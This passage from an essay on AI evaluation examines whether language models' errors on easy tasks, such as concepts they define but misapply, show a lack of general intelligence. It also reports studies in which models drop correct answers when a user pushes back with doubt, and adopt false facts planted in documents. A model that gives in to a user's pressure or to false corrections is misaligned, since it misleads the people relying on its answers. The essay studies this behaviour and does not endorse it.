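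People also do less well on the exam than its name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the researchers had chosen questions that some model failed and most people passed. By this measure, a single wrong answer to an easy question is weak evidence against general intelligence, because people get about 9% of the exam's questions wrong.

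The strictest score also can't isolate the effect of rewording. A model can fail a family because it got a reworded version wrong, or because it answered the same question correctly three times and incorrectly the fourth. Both failures matter to anyone relying on the model, but only the first suggests that it depends on familiar wording. These faults may also not last long. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models improved significantly on the exam within six months, and invites the public to submit new questions that the models still get wrong.

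### Explaining a concept and then misapplying it

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages that were supposedly just facades.

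They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a haiku, a dominant strategy and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, the failure score was 0.55. On this scale, 1 means no better than guessing, so they were wrong about 28% of the time.
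- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit a text so that it became an example, or stopped being one, they also failed 40% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues use these failures to question most tests of AI. An exam can cover only a tiny part of a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels every possible example as valid or not. They define a "keystone" as a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does,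 it may pass the keystone questions and still not have the correct interpretation. Its exam results would then be much weaker evidence of understanding than a student's.

Students often memorise definitions they can't use, so the weak point in the argument is its claim that no person could do this. Around 1990, the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that his students could recite Newton's third law, but many still thought that when a heavy truck hits a small car, the truck pushes harder on the car than the car pushes on the truck. Under the law, the two forces are equal. Mazur's students were clearly intelligent, so this kind of error shows that someone hasn't understood a particular concept, but it can't rule out general intelligence.

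The study is open to other criticisms. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail these tasks, but human scores on the same tasks would have been much more convincing. Some of the psychology questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias a post shows. The models tested are also now obsolete.

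A second experiment, which needed no human judges, had each model produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, assess whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did so less often than DeepSeek's ordinary model. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since the DeepSeek reasoning model was no better overall at applying the concepts.

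In a third experiment, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded the answers. One Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Across all models, about 31% of grades differed from what they should have been. The researchers call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also accept its own mistakes. But a mistake in counting generations would also raise the figure, so it isn't strictly a lower bound.

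Later work has found a similar gap in software engineering. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models know the terms well and notice when a definition belongs to the wrong context. They are much less reliable when a definition is about the right subject but incomplete, and they reject some correct definitions because they invent faults in them. The study proposes that models have only a superficial grasp of how the concepts relate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a milder assessment of the overall evidence, describing models' understanding as "real but uneven".

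This error is worse than a changed answer because it affects many unrelated concepts. Mazur's students had trouble with forces, but they probably didn't also misapply haikus, dominant strategies and the sunk cost fallacy after defining them perfectly. A system that had memorized a library without gaining the ability to handle new tasks would be expected to recite everything and apply little of it. The seven models were well short of that extreme, since they usually applied the concepts correctly.

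### Telling good corrections from bad ones

A system that makes all these mistakes can still do well if it learns from the replies. Refusing to accept good evidence, as ChatGPT did over Greenland, is therefore a serious fault, but so is giving in to bad evidence. One simple score that covers both is

*share of true corrections accepted − share of false corrections accepted*

A model that accepts every correction scores zero, as does one that accepts none. A model that accepts 90% of true corrections and 20% of false ones scores 70 points.

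In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models a range of classification tasks and then challenged their answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Such remarks contain no evidence about the subject, although a person might also take them as a hint that something was wrong.

In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested how models respond to documents that contain errors. They took facts such as drug doses and sports records, changed them by varying amounts, and showed models the altered text. When a model had known the right answer, it adopted the false one more than 60% of the time. It did so less often when the false figure was far from the truth or when the model had been confident in its first answer. We would expect both tendencies from a system that weighs evidence, even if these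 models trusted the documents too much. The result may also overstate how easily the models are misled, because people who are given a document and asked a question often assume that the answer should come from the document.

A model can be too reluctant to change an answer simply because it can see that it gave it, and also too sensitive to criticism. In a 2025 study led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, models answered a question with two options, received advice from another source, and then answered again. They changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer than when it was hidden, although seeing it gave them no new information about the question. They also gave much more weight to advice that disagreed with their first answer than to advice that agreed.

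The hardest part seems to be knowing whether new information should change a conclusion. In a 1989 experiment, Ruth Byrne told people that if Lisa has an essay to write, she studies late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. 96% concluded that she studies late. The share fell to 38% when people were also told that she studies late if the library stays open, since it might be closed. In 2024 Bryan Wilie and colleagues gave about 30 language models problems of this type, along with others in which the new information should not change the conclusion. Models that were good at withdrawing a conclusion were often bad at keeping one, which suggests that many tended to change their answers whether or not the new information justified it.

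People fail such tests too, particularly when others are watching. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, a task they almost never got wrong alone. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time. Many later said they had known the right answer. A chatbot that gives in to an annoyed user may likewise have learned to be agreeable without losing the ability to judge. An evaluator can check this by presenting the same evidence in a new conversation, where there is no annoyed user to please.

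If the model still can't separate good evidence from bad when the evidence is new to it, on many different subjects, the case against its general intelligence is strong. It can't have memorised the right response to evidence it has never seen, and most unfamiliar tasks require changing course when the first attempt goes wrong. These studies don't establish that today's best models have this fault. They cover models from 2023 to 2025, and several of the results show models responding to evidence in roughly the right way, but too strongly or too weakly.

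### Easy for whom?

Defenders of AI can reply that "easy" means easy for people, and that another kind of mind may find different things easy. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and draughts than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was that animals' perception has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent. Counting mugs feels simple because we don't notice the visual processing it requires.

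Human abilities would look uneven by another species' standards. In a 2007 experiment, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second, covered them, and had chimpanzees and students touch their positions in numerical order. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, got about 80% of the trials right, while the students got about 40%. The students had practised far less, and later researchers found that people could catch up with training. Still, someone who judged people only by this task might not expect them to be able to prove theorems.

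This is a good reply to Hassabis's argument, but a defender who uses it also has to give less weight to a model's successes. Mitchell points out that tests designed for people contain unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. If the difference between minds excuses a model's failure to count mugs, a top score on the bar exam also proves less. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about keystones leads to the same conclusion.

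The reply also doesn't help much with the last three kinds of error on the list. When a model solves a problem and then fails a reworded version, the evidence that it should have solved the second version is its own answer to the first, not what people find easy. The same is true when it misuses a concept it has just defined or abandons a right answer because someone expressed doubt. Some allowance for a different kind of mind is still reasonable, since a new wording may reach the network as quite different tokens, but the comparison is still with the model's own answers.

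The reply also fails under Chen and colleagues' definition, which covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Counting the mugs in a picture is one of those tasks, regardless of how hard it is for a machine.
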